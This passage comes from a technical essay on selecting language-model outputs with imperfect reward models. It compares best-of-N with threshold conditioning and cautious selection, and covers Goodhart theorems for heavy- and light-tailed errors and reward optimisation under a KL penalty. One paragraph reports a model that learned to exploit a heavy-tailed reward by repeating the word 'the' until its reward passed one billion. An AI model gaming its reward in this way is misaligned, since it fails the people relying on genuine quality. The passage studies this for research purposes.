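| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On all three sets, caution did better than best-of-N, even when best-of-N used its best N. This fits the argument that a second source of information can achieve more than weaker selection. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the score and picking the most typical answer worked better still, so the reward model was doing harm there and caution removed only part of that harm.

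Predicting a random network's features gave at most 74.9% accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512, compared with 81.0% for predicting the reward model's features at the same penalty strength. Larger predictors fitted the features more closely but led to slightly worse answers being selected, presumably because they also predicted unusual text well.

Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and caution moved it to 996th place. A predictor trained on properly formatted answers could reject this one without detecting any mistake in its reasoning.

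### Lost gains, extra parameters and the wrong tail

Critics object that these methods make too little use of an accurate score. With ARMO-RM on GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism's improvement was more than ten percentage points smaller than best-of-N's, even at the best β the researchers tried. *From Curiosity to Caution* similarly objects that InferenceTimePessimism penalises all unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

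One reply is that the loss comes from the setting rather than the method, since a low enough temperature or β recovers ordinary best-of-N. This is true, but choosing that setting requires knowing that the scorer is good. The other reply is that accepting these losses protects against poor scorers. With OASST on the same problems, InferenceTimePessimism avoided a 12% fall in accuracy. Whether this protection justifies the losses depends on how common such scorers are. In the tests by Gui, Shao and colleagues, limiting N would have helped in only nine of 130 cases.

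The methods also add parameters. Soft best-of-N has a temperature as well as N, and Best-of-Tails has a temperature, κ₀ and K. Huang and colleagues reply that their method is easier to tune because it separates the number of samples from how far to trust the score. N can be as large as the budget allows, and only β controls the trust. The ideal β still depends on the scorer's error and the comparator's coverage, which are both usually unknown. HedgeTune can tune a temperature if labels are available, but the same labels can tune N in ordinary best-of-N. Caution seems less sensitive to its setting. On GSM8K at N = 512, accuracy was 80.2% when the penalty had 60% of the total weight and 81.0% at 80%, although it fell to 72.5% at 20%.

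A more specific objection to Best-of-Tails is that it uses the tail of the scores as a stand-in for the tail of the errors. It therefore treats two scorers with identical score distributions the same way, even if one is perfect and the other is wrong about every top candidate. The inflated score of 0.9 raised κ and made the selection more cautious, but a correct score of 0.9 would have had the same effect.

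Defenders can reply that the score tail can be estimated for every prompt without labels, and that adapting to it worked better in the experiments than one fixed weighting. Those results support adapting to the tail as a rule of thumb for the scorers tested. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 draws, that score distributions with several peaks can make it inaccurate, and that their formula for α is a heuristic.

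## Which rule does worse when errors hold the top ranks

People who disagree about which rule is more exposed to high-scoring errors are often comparing best-of-N with different thresholds. Compared with best-of-100, a threshold that takes as many draws looks slightly worse, while one that returns equally high-ranking candidates looks much better.

### Three ways to match the rules

Suppose one base candidate in 10,000 is an error, and these errors outscore everything else. Best-of-100 returns an error whenever its batch contains at least one, which has probability

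1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100 = 0.995%.

Threshold conditioning returns an error with probability 0.0001/alpha if alpha is at least 0.0001. Whether it does worse than best-of-N with N = 100 therefore depends on the choice of alpha.

A threshold takes 1/alpha draws on average, so matching the number of draws gives an alpha of 1% and a risk of 1.00%.

The mean quantile is 1 − alpha/2 for a threshold and N/(N+1) for best-of-N. The two are equal when alpha is 2/(N+1), which is 1.98% when N = 100. At that alpha, the risk is about 0.50%.

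To match the KL divergence, ln(1/alpha) must equal ln N − (N−1)/N, so alpha is e^((N−1)/N)/N, or 2.69%, and the risk is about 0.37%. Beirami and colleagues showed that the best-of-N formula is an upper bound, so the matching cutoff may be even looser, and the risk lower, when the generator produces repeated outputs.

| Rule | Top fraction | Average draws | Mean quantile | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
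| Best-of-100 | – | 100 | 0.990 | 0.995% |
| Threshold, equal draws | 1.00% | 100 | 0.995 | 1.00% |
| Threshold, equal mean quantile | 1.98% | 50.5 | 0.990 | 0.505% |
| Threshold, equal KL divergence | 2.69% | 37.2 | 0.987 | 0.372% |

The small difference at equal draws comes from batches with more than one error. Rejection sampling returns every error it draws, while best-of-100 returns at most one per batch. With so few errors, two rarely fall in the same batch.

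Errors hold the top ranks more often as N grows. At N = 10,000, the average batch contains one error, and best-of-N returns an error 63% of the time. The threshold with equal draws then accepts only errors, while the one with an equal mean quantile returns them 50% of the time and the one with equal KL divergence 37%. These last two return errors less often than best-of-N until N reaches about 16,000 and 25,000 respectively, when best-of-N returns an error at least 80% of the time.

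For someone choosing a rule, the most useful comparison is probably the one that matches the two rules on mean quantile. At the same mean quantile, a threshold can use half the draws and carry half the risk. Best-of-50 also halves the risk, but its winners have a lower mean quantile, at 0.980.

### Errors just above or just below the cutoff

When both rules use the same number of draws, the threshold gives every rank in the top 1/N at least as much weight as best-of-N does, because it applies the full multiplier of N across that band. This holds for errors anywhere in the band, including those below the very top. Any accuracy advantage for the threshold must therefore come from excluding the lower ranks.

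When the threshold is set so that its selected candidates have the same mean score quantile as those from best-of-100, it accepts candidates above the 98th percentile and makes each 50.5 times as likely as it was before selection. Best-of-100 increases the likelihood by more than that only above the 99.3rd percentile. The threshold therefore selects errors in the top 0.7% less often than best-of-100 does, but selects errors between the 98th and 99.3rd percentiles more often.

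The table shows what happens when errors fill a band containing 0.1% of candidates and everything else is good.

| Percentiles that the errors fill | Cutoff at top 1% | Cutoff at top 1.98% | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9 to 100 | 10% | 5.05% | 9.5% |
| 99.0 to 99.1 | 10% | 5.05% | 3.9% |
| 98.9 to 99.0 | 0% | 5.05% | 3.5% |

Moving the errors from just above the 99th percentile to just below it hardly affects best-of-100, but it lowers the risk under the 1% cutoff from 10% to zero. Loosening the cutoff from the top 1% to the top 1.1% then raises the risk from zero to 9.1%. The risk under best-of-N changes gradually because the runner-up's score, which acts as its cutoff, varies from run to run.

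An operator who doesn't know where the errors lie can't count on the cutoff to exclude them. A fixed score cutoff may accept an error on one prompt and reject the same kind of error on the next.

### A classifier that ranks some errors first

Now suppose that half of all candidates are correct. Errors fill the top 0.5% of scores, the correct candidates come next, and the remaining errors come last. The quality curve is 1 between quantiles 0.495 and 0.995, and 0 elsewhere.

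A cutoff at the top 50.5% accepts every correct candidate, and the only errors it accepts are the top-ranked ones. Its accuracy is 0.5/0.505, or 99.0%, and it takes about two draws on average to get an accepted candidate. A looser cutoff also admits errors from the bottom ranks. If the cutoff is tightened to a smaller top fraction alpha, it discards correct candidates but keeps all the top-ranked errors, so accuracy is 1 − 0.005/alpha, which falls to zero at the top 0.5%.

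Best-of-N returns a correct candidate if no draw lands in the top 0.5% and at least one lands above quantile 0.495. The probability of this is

0.995^N − 0.495^N.

| Average draws | Threshold | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0% | 74.5% |
| 7 | 96.5% | 95.8% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 50 | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 60.6% |
| 200 | 0% | 36.7% |

Best-of-N reaches its highest accuracy, 95.8%, at N = 7, still below the best threshold. But from ten draws onwards it is slightly more accurate than a threshold with the same average number of draws, and the gap widens. At 200 draws the threshold accepts only errors, while best-of-200 is still right whenever its batch contains none of those errors.

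Thresholding works better when the cutoff is well placed, but overly strict selection harms best-of-N less. Neither result supports using 100 draws here, since a single unselected candidate is right 50% of the time and two draws are enough to reach 99%.

Dorner and colleagues' efficiency theorem says that if the ROC curve is concave, a threshold is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws. The theorem doesn't apply here because the curve isn't concave. The true positive rate stays at zero until the false positive rate reaches 1%, then jumps to 100%.

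Their proof fails at the step that uses Jensen's inequality. A candidate has to outscore its best rival, so the rival's quantile acts as a bar. The step requires the share of base candidates that are both wrong and above the bar to be a convex function of the bar. Here that share stays at 0.5% as the bar rises from quantile 0.495 to 0.995, then falls to zero, so the function is concave over this range.

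At the average bar for best-of-100, quantile 0.99, errors above the bar make up 0.5% of all samples, and multiplying by 100 gives the threshold's error rate of 50%. But in 39% of cases the bar is one of the top-ranked errors, and an error then has to beat another error to be selected. These cases lower the average share to 0.394%, which gives best-of-100 an error rate of 39.4%. At smaller budgets, the convex bend at quantile 0.495 matters more, and the threshold has the lower error rate even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

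*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes a repair for such curves that replaces each score with the estimated chance that the scored item is correct, keeping the order of the scores as far as possible. The repaired score's ROC curve is the smallest concave curve on or above the original.

In the example, the repair merges the top 50.5% of candidates into one group with the same score. Best-of-100 then picks at random within that group and is right 99.0% of the time instead of 60.6%. The repair requires enough labelled candidates from the top 0.5% to show that they are wrong. Using those labels to move the top 0.5% to the bottom of the ranking would work even better.

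### When a stricter cutoff starts to hurt

Tightening a cutoff discards the lowest-scoring candidates that it used to accept. The average of the remaining candidates rises only if the discarded ones were worse than average. In terms of the quality curve, the threshold's value T(alpha) changes at the rate

dT/dalpha = (Q(1 − alpha) − T(alpha)) / alpha.

Tightening the threshold reduces alpha, which helps while quality at the cutoff, Q(1 − alpha), is below the average quality above it, T(alpha). For answers that are either right or wrong, Dorner and colleagues obtained an equivalent condition on the ROC curve. Stricter selection helps where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate multiplied by the slope of the curve, which means the straight line from the origin to the current point is steeper than the curve at that point.

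The condition can hold even when the top ranks contain errors. In the example above, tightening the threshold from the top 60% to the top 50.5% raises accuracy because every candidate it discards is wrong. The remaining group is 99.0% correct, and tightening further lowers accuracy because it discards only correct candidates.

Whether tightening a cutoff raises or lowers accuracy can depend on where the cutoff already is. Suppose errors fill the bottom half of the ranks and a narrow band between the 70th and 71st percentiles. If the cutoff keeps the top 50%, 98.0% of the kept candidates are correct. Tightening to the top 30% lowers this to 96.7%, because it discards correct candidates and keeps the band of errors. Tightening to the top 29% removes the band and raises accuracy to 100%. An operator who stopped tightening when accuracy first fell would miss this improvement.

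### The shape theorem

Best-of-N avoids this problem in the last example, where its accuracy rises with every extra draw. Its weights change too gradually for the narrow band of errors to ever outweigh the good candidates above and below it.

In October 2026, Gui, Shao and colleagues proved that the average true quality of best-of-N changes direction no more often, as N increases, than the quality curve does. If the curve never falls, the average never falls as N increases. If the curve rises to a single peak and then falls, the average has at most one peak.

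In the simplest case, the curve has a single peak, at quantile u*. An extra draw adds a gain from the curve's rise below u* and a loss from its fall above u*, with each rise or fall weighted by u^N·(1−u), as before. Dividing every weight by u*^N doesn't change whether the gain exceeds the loss, and it leaves a factor (u/u*)^N that shrinks with N below u* and grows with N above it. The gain therefore shrinks relative to the loss, so once an extra draw stops helping, no later draw helps either.

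This explains the peak at N = 7 in the example with top-ranked errors. Quality rises by 1 at quantile 0.495 and falls by 1 at quantile 0.995, so going from N to N + 1 draws changes accuracy by

0.505 · 0.495^N − 0.005 · 0.995^N.

This is positive up to N = 6 and negative from N = 7. The errors begin to dominate at such a small N because seven draws already provide almost all the benefit of avoiding the bottom half.

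For curves with more turns, the proof adapts Descartes' rule of signs, which limits a polynomial's positive roots to the number of sign changes among its coefficients. Rises and falls in the quality curve replace the positive and negative coefficients. The proof also shows that for large N, best-of-N's quality rises or falls with N in the same direction as the last stretch of the curve, so it must eventually decline if quality falls at the very top.

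Best-of-N accuracy can change direction fewer times than the curve. If only the candidates between the 10th and 50th percentiles are correct, the curve rises and then falls, but best-of-N accuracy falls immediately, from 40% with one draw to 24% with two. Accuracy above a threshold also can't change direction more often than the curve, because it does so only where the curve crosses it, and the curve has to change direction between crossings. But it can change direction when best-of-N accuracy doesn't, as in this example.

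Gui and colleagues proved a matching result for a finite pool of scored candidates. If a best-of-N curve computed from the pool turns, average quality across the pool's ranks must also turn. Sampling noise can create false turns in those averages, but it can't hide a turn that appears in the best-of-N curve.

The theorem also applies to an average over many prompts, but the averaged quality curve may have two peaks if quality peaks at low ranks on easy prompts and at high ranks on hard ones. In that case, stopping at the first draw that doesn't help is no longer safe. Gui and colleagues recommend examining such groups of prompts separately.

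### Ties at the top of the scale

The calculations so far assume that the classifier can always tell its highest-scoring candidates apart. Language models used as judges often can't. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which studies the evaluation of research-level mathematics, two Qwen3 models gave most solutions scores close to 10 on a 1-to-10 scale. Two GPT-OSS models used much more of the scale.

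The scoring format also affects selection. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 responses in several formats. With a pass-or-fail verdict, two or more responses tied for the top score on 77–78% of prompts, so chance decided most selections. A scale from 0 to 100 did better, but it separated responses only as finely as 7 to 12 equally used levels would.

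Trained reward models seem to have fewer ties that affect which responses are selected. Gui and colleagues examined pools of 32 responses. For the median combination of task and reward model, 73.2% of prompts had a tie somewhere in the pool, but only 7.0% had one that crossed the boundary between the top four responses and the rest.

A tie at the maximum score can also protect against errors, because it limits how strictly either rule can select. Suppose 5% of candidates receive the maximum score, including all the errors, which make up one in 10,000 candidates. A cutoff at the maximum returns an error 0.2% of the time and takes 20 draws on average. Best-of-100 also returns an error about 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.995% when the errors outscore everything else. Larger values of N don't raise the risk above 0.2%, because about 499 good candidates receive the top score for every error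 that does.

Threshold conditioning could use more than 20 draws only by rejecting some top-scoring candidates at random. Dorner and colleagues did this to extend their simulations on individual questions, and the extra draws did not improve accuracy.

The protection disappears if few good candidates reach the maximum, and when many do, the rule can no longer choose the best of them. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this loss on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's coarse scores tied in 67% of pairwise comparisons, and selection by score achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have given. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised this figure from 21.1% to 61.2%.

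Rescoring candidates can break ties, but the result depends partly on chance. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that when a judge scored the same response repeatedly, at least one rating in five differed from its most frequent score for that response. Because most scores lie in a narrow range near the top, such small differences can change which response is selected.

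With a pass-or-fail verifier, every accepted candidate shares the top score. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that false positives then lower the chance of returning a correct answer by at most N times the false positive rate, so they have little effect when N is small. For a generator that is right 10% of the time and the earlier classifier, which passes 90% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, the chance falls by about two percentage points with ten draws and nine with unlimited draws.

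The same paper shows that taking a majority vote over several verifier checks makes accepted answers less reliable if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Suppose 2% of wrong answers are deceptive, and the verifier passes these 60% of the time, correct answers 90% of the time, and other wrong answers never. With the same generator, 89.3% of the answers accepted by a single check are correct. A majority vote over many independent checks accepts every correct answer and every deceptive one, which lowers precision to 84.7%.

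## How the error's tail decides the outcome when errors are independent of quality

The examples so far placed the errors at chosen ranks. Several researchers have instead derived the ranks from a model in which each score is the candidate's true quality plus a random error independent of quality. In this model, the result of very strong selection depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

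### The model and its floor

Let q be a candidate's quality and x its error, so that the score is q + x. Independence means that good and bad candidates have the same distribution of errors. Both rules use only the order of the scores, so the score only has to equal q + x after some order-preserving change of scale, such as converting probabilities to log-odds.

When errors are independent of quality, threshold conditioning never lowers average quality below that of the base distribution. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, 2023) gives a proof. Among candidates with a particular error x, those that pass a cutoff t are the ones with quality of at least t − x, and removing the lowest values from a distribution can't lower its average. This holds for every x, so it holds for all passing candidates together. Best-of-N can't lower average quality either, because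 it is threshold conditioning at the runner-up's score.

The invented story completions therefore can't come from this model on any scale. Harmless completions make up 90% of the base distribution but 20% of the top thousandth.

### Two theorems on conditioning

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Thomas and Kwa studied when it holds for threshold conditioning with independent errors, and proved one theorem for heavy-tailed errors and one for light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues later restated both.

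The heavy-tailed theorem has three conditions. Average quality must be finite. The error must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: for large t, the sum of two independent errors must be twice as likely to exceed t as a single error is. Finally, quality must have a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. For some power p greater than 1,

t^p · P(q > t) / P(x > t) → 0 as t grows.

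Under these conditions, the average quality of candidates that score above t returns to the base average as t grows, so selection eventually stops improving average quality. Thomas and Kwa call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

When error has a much heavier tail than quality, an extreme score is more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality. Suppose a candidate's score is its quality plus an error, errors exceed x with probability x^(−3) when x is large, and the cutoff is 100. A candidate of quality 0 passes if its error exceeds 100, and a candidate of quality 1 passes if its error exceeds 99. The better candidate is only 3% more likely to pass, so passing is almost no evidence of quality. If the errors are instead Gaussian with standard deviation 1, even a cutoff of 10 makes the better candidate about 15,000 times as likely to pass.

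The full proof divides candidates by quality into four ranges. Candidates of very low quality are too rare to affect the average. Across the broad middle range, every candidate has nearly the same chance of passing, so selection barely changes the distribution of quality. In the third range, passing candidates have both fairly high quality and fairly large error, a combination that the subexponential condition makes much rarer than a single huge error. In the last range, quality alone nearly reaches the cutoff. Such candidates are rare, but each adds about t to the total quality, so their share of the passing candidates has to shrink faster than 1/t, which is why p must exceed 1.

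The light-tailed theorem requires that

P(x > t + 1) / P(x > t) → 0 as t grows,

which holds for Gaussian errors. If quality has a finite average but no upper limit, the average quality of passing candidates then grows without limit. For any level c, a candidate with quality below c needs an error at least one unit larger than a candidate with quality above c + 1. At high cutoffs, that extra unit becomes so improbable that almost none of the passing candidates have quality below c. The argument works for any tail of the quality distribution.

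Exponential tails fall between the cases covered by the two theorems. With a Laplace error of scale b, each extra unit of error multiplies the probability by the same factor, e^(−1/b), however large the error is. If quality is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average quality of passing candidates levels off at 1/b as the threshold rises. This is one standard deviation above the base average for b = 1 and two for b = 0.5.

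If quality has the heavier tail, the first theorem applies with quality and error swapped. The average error then returns to its base value, and nearly all of an extreme score is real quality. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore dangerous only if quality doesn't have a comparably heavy tail.

### Correlation among the top candidates

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same model for particular distributions. They tracked the correlation between score and quality among candidates above the cutoff. They call Goodhart's law weak if further selection is useless and strong if it is harmful.

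In the first example, quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. If the average error is 0.1, every cutoff stricter than about the top 10% gives the same average quality, 0.90. Above that point, score and quality are uncorrelated, so a stricter cutoff requires more draws without raising average quality.

With power-law errors, the correlation between quality and score among passing candidates becomes negative. Suppose the density of the error falls as x^(−3.5). Errors above a large value then average five-thirds of that value. At a cutoff of 11, a candidate of quality 0 needs an error above 11, so it scores 18.3 on average if it passes. A candidate of quality 1 needs an error above only 10, and it scores 17.7 on average if it passes.

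This can happen even when the overall correlation between score and quality is 0.99. With these errors and that correlation, average quality reaches about 0.965 at a cutoff near the top 3.5%. It falls to 0.64 when about one candidate in 18,000 passes, and to 0.52, close to the base average of 0.5, when about one in 2.8 million does.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough limit, that the accepted top fraction should be no smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to quality's. For a correlation of 0.99, this means accepting at least the top 14%. That is too cautious here, since the best cutoff is about four times stricter. The limit is also far too cautious in one of their examples, where both quality and error follow power laws and the error has the heavier tail. The limit there is one candidate in 256, but quality starts to fall only when about one in four million passes.

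When quality and errors are both Gaussian, the correlation among top candidates also tends to zero, but very slowly, and average quality keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. So a vanishing correlation does not by itself show that selection has stopped working.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve the case of log-normal errors. In their numerical calculations, quality rose, fell and then rose again as the cutoff increased, though they warned that the numbers might be unreliable. Thomas and Kwa's theorem covers log-normal errors when quality is bounded, so in that case average quality must eventually return to the base average as the cutoff keeps rising.

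### Three limits for bounded quality

True quality often has a maximum, as when an answer is either right or wrong. Gui and colleagues proved a theorem for this case that covers heavy, exponential and lighter tails together. The result depends on how steeply the logarithm of the error's density falls at very large errors. The limit of this downward slope, λ, measures how much less likely each extra unit of error is, in nats.

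As the score grows, the average quality of candidates with that score tends to

E[q·e^(λq)] / E[e^(λq)],

where both averages are over the base distribution. An extreme score therefore reweights candidates by e^(λq). The theorem requires the limit λ to exist and some candidates to have quality arbitrarily close to the maximum.

For Gaussian errors, the log-density keeps getting steeper, so λ is infinite and average quality tends to the maximum. For Laplace errors of scale b, λ is 1/b, and average quality levels off between the base average and the maximum. For Student-t, Pareto and log-normal errors, the log-density flattens out, so λ is zero and average quality returns to the base average.

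The plateau is easy to calculate when quality is either 0 or 1. A candidate with score s has an error of s − 1 if it is good and s if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is good are the base odds multiplied by the density of the error at s − 1 and divided by the density at s. For Laplace errors, this ratio is e^(1/b) at every score of 1 or more. Starting from even odds, the chance that the candidate is good is

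e^(1/b) / (1 + e^(1/b)),

which is 73% for b = 1 and 88% for b = 0.5. If only 10% of base candidates are good, the same errors give plateaus of 23% and 45%.

The factor e^(1/b) is also the slope of the ROC curve at the origin, which limited accuracy in the earlier comparison of the two rules. The slope is 2.7 for b = 1 and 7.4 for b = 0.5. It is infinite for Gaussian errors. For Student-t errors it is 1, so the classifier does no better than chance at the strictest cutoffs.

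The table shows the chance that a candidate is good, given its score, when the base odds are even and the errors have scale 1.

| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 73% | 51% |

At a score of 2, a candidate is slightly more likely to be good under the Student-t errors than under the Laplace errors. Someone who looked only at moderate scores could easily prefer the scorer with Student-t errors, which fails at high scores.

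Gui and colleagues also showed that if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for Gaussian and Laplace errors, average quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality. If the logarithm isn't concave, there is some distribution of quality, with only two possible values, for which average quality falls at some point as the score rises.

A few heavy-tailed errors are enough to change the limit. Suppose most errors are Gaussian, but one candidate in 10,000 gets a Student-t error instead. The Gaussian tail falls so fast that almost all the highest scores come from those few candidates, and the average quality of the selected candidates returns to the base average. The effect is small for small N, since a batch of 100 contains such a candidate only about 1% of the time.

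### The same limits for best-of-N

These results apply to candidates that score at or above a high threshold, but the runner-up identity extends them to best-of-N. The average quality of the best-of-N pick is the threshold result averaged over cutoffs set by the runner-up's score. As N grows, the runner-up's score almost certainly exceeds any fixed level, so the pick's average quality approaches the same limit as under a rising threshold.

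When quality has no upper limit, the effect of an occasional low runner-up needs a separate check. If the error is light-tailed, a low cutoff still gives at least the base average, so it can't stop best-of-N's average quality from growing without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, the average quality above a cutoff stays below some fixed number at every cutoff. The effect of low runner-ups therefore vanishes as N grows and they become rarer, and best-of-N returns to the base average, as threshold conditioning does.

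Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N for N up to 65,536, with 100 trials at each setting. They set the standard deviation of quality to twice that of the error, except with Lévy errors, which have infinite variance. With Gaussian errors, quality kept rising as N grew. With log-normal or Student-t errors, quality rose and then fell. The decline began at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of these six cases, and much later in the sixth, where quality also had a fairly heavy tail. With Lévy errors, whose tail is extremely heavy, selection never noticeably improved quality.

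### How quickly the limit arrives

With Laplace errors, quality plateaus almost immediately as selection gets stricter. If quality takes two values with even odds and the error scale is 1, any cutoff at the top 34% or stricter yields the same 73% share of good outputs. Best-of-10 is already within 1.5 percentage points of that share, so drawing more samples barely helps.

With Gaussian errors, quality keeps improving as N grows, but slowly. If quality is uniform, the gap between the quality of the best-of-N selection and the maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ln N). Halving the gap therefore requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

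For Student-t errors with ν degrees of freedom, Gui and colleagues proved that the advantage of best-of-N over the base average eventually shrinks in proportion to

N^(−1/ν).

The winner's score grows roughly as N^(1/ν) because the tail of the error falls as x^(−ν). At a score s, the error's log-density falls at a rate of about (ν + 1)/s. This rate shrinks as s grows, so a higher winning score is weaker evidence of quality. With heavier tails, the winning score grows faster with N, so the advantage of selection disappears at a smaller N.

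When quality is either good or bad with even odds, and the error distribution has three degrees of freedom, best-of-N works best at N = 11, where about 73% of winners are good. The share falls to about 66% at N = 100, 58% at N = 1,000 and 52% at N = 100,000.

The advantage from threshold conditioning declines at the same rate as the advantage from best-of-N, with a slightly different constant. With three degrees of freedom, a cutoff at the top 1/N eventually keeps about 16% less of the advantage than best-of-N does, while a cutoff matched to best-of-N on mean quantile keeps about 6% more. The choice between the rules matters much less here than the choice of N.

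A Student-t distribution with ν = 30 belongs to the same class, but it looks harmless at N = 512, where the factor N^(−1/ν) is still 0.81, compared with 0.08 for ν = 2.5. Halving the advantage takes 2^ν times as many draws, which is 8 times for ν = 3 and about a billion times for ν = 30.

The decline also starts later when the error's tail is lighter. Gui and colleagues estimate that best-of-N peaks near N = 1/P(T > √ν), where T has a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, provided the errors are large compared with the range of quality. This gives 4, 11 and 26 draws for ν = 1, 3 and 5, close to the exact peaks they calculated, which are 5, 11 and 22 to 24. For ν = 30 it gives roughly 330,000, so quality is still rising at N = 512. Anyone limited to a few hundred draws can treat such errors as Gaussian.

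Gui and colleagues tested the classification on synthetic candidates with uniformly distributed quality. They simulated 20,000 batches of 512 candidates for each setting, with six correlations between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95. With Gaussian errors, quality rose at every correlation. With Laplace errors, it levelled off without a clear decline. With Student-t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom, it rose and then clearly fell at all six correlations. Student-t errors with 10 degrees of freedom gave mixed results, and those with 30 gave results similar to Gaussian errors.

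A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller, but didn't prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the fall in quality between the peak and N = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak was at N = 128 and the fall was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to notice in most applications.

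When they made quality Gaussian instead of uniform, fewer settings showed a decline by N = 512. Their theorem doesn't apply to Gaussian quality, which is unbounded, but Thomas and Kwa's theorem does, and it implies that average quality eventually returns to the base average in every setting with Student-t errors.

### Optimisation with a KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues also studied optimisation with a KL penalty. They proved that if scores under the base distribution are heavy-tailed with a finite average, another distribution can have both an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base.

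The construction makes a few extreme scores more common. Suppose a score exceeds x with probability x^(−3), so the base distribution produces a score above one million once in 10^18 draws. Raising that probability to one in a thousand, while leaving the other outputs in their original proportions, increases the average score by about 1,500 with a KL divergence of only 0.034 nats. If the scores had an exponential tail of scale 1 instead, the same change would give a KL divergence of about 1,000 nats.

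The theorem extends to language models because a model's word choices determine the text it produces, and the score depends only on the finished text. If true quality is light-tailed, a second theorem shows that average quality stays close to the base average when the KL divergence is small. In that case, heavy-tailed errors therefore allow policies with very high average scores and almost no improvement in quality. If quality is also heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that average quality stays close to the base average.

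*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024) points out that such a policy would be hard to detect because it only rarely produces an output with an extreme score and otherwise behaves like the base model.

This result differs from the one on conditioning in three ways. First, it doesn't require error and quality to be independent. Second, it shows that bad policies with excellent penalised scores exist, but not that training will find them, whereas conditioning on a high score fully determines the distribution of outputs. Third, it depends on the size of the scores, as with the adversarial sentence earlier. In the example above, the policy makes some outputs 10^15 times as likely, and best-of-N would need at least 10^15 draws to do the same.

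The remedies differ as well. The 2024 post suggests capping either the reward or, as quantilizers do, how much more likely any action can become. Replacing scores with their quantiles caps the reward and blocks the exploit, but does not affect conditioning or best-of-N. Capping the increase in likelihood weakens selection, so it helps both rules only by stopping them before quality has fallen far.

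A KL penalty works much better when quality and error are independent and both light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that in this case, if quality has no upper limit and scores are continuous, the optimal policy's average quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

They also trained a one-billion-parameter language model on a reward that combined a reward model's score, which stood in for true quality, with an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training automatically adjusted the penalty to target a fixed KL divergence. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it repeated the word a great many times, and its reward passed one billion. This shows that training can lead a model to exploit such an error, though the researchers note that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

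### Whether independence is plausible

The main objection to the theorems on conditioning is that real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the post in which Thomas and Kwa introduced the results, argued that proxies usually fail because they behave differently in unfamiliar situations, and didn't expect such errors to resemble independent noise. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling mannequins. A human expert may judge ordinary research proposals well and still misjudge one written to manipulate the reader.

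Thomas and Kwa called independence between error and quality a very strong assumption. They expected more complicated plans to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate, so both quality and error would vary more among those plans. They also noted that dependence can help, since some excellent work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check.

Another commenter objected to the word "catastrophic" for a result no worse than the base average. Thomas and Kwa replied that the independence assumption followed from the kind of failure they set out to study. They wanted to show that selection can fail even when nothing links errors to low quality, since other researchers had already shown that optimising one goal can damage another. They advised anyone who relies on a classifier to have evidence that its errors are light-tailed, a reason to think that training will behave differently from conditioning,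 or an explanation of how dependence helps.

They also expected similar theorems to hold under much weaker assumptions, but in 2024 Kwa and colleagues reported that the obvious ways of weakening independence make the light-tailed theorem false. The objection therefore matters more for the light-tailed result than for the heavy-tailed one. Heavy-tailed errors can cancel the benefit of selection even when they are independent of quality, but light-tailed errors guarantee good results only if the independence assumption, or something close to it, is true.

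## What changes when errors depend on quality

When errors are independent of quality, selection never lowers average quality below that of the base distribution, and Gaussian errors are harmless. Both results can fail if the classifier makes larger errors on bad candidates than on good ones.

Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct. Scores are Gaussian, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for incorrect ones. If quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, errors are Gaussian with mean zero in both groups, but are typically 1.5 times as large for incorrect answers. The table shows the share of selected answers that are correct.

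| N | Cutoff at the top 1/N | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
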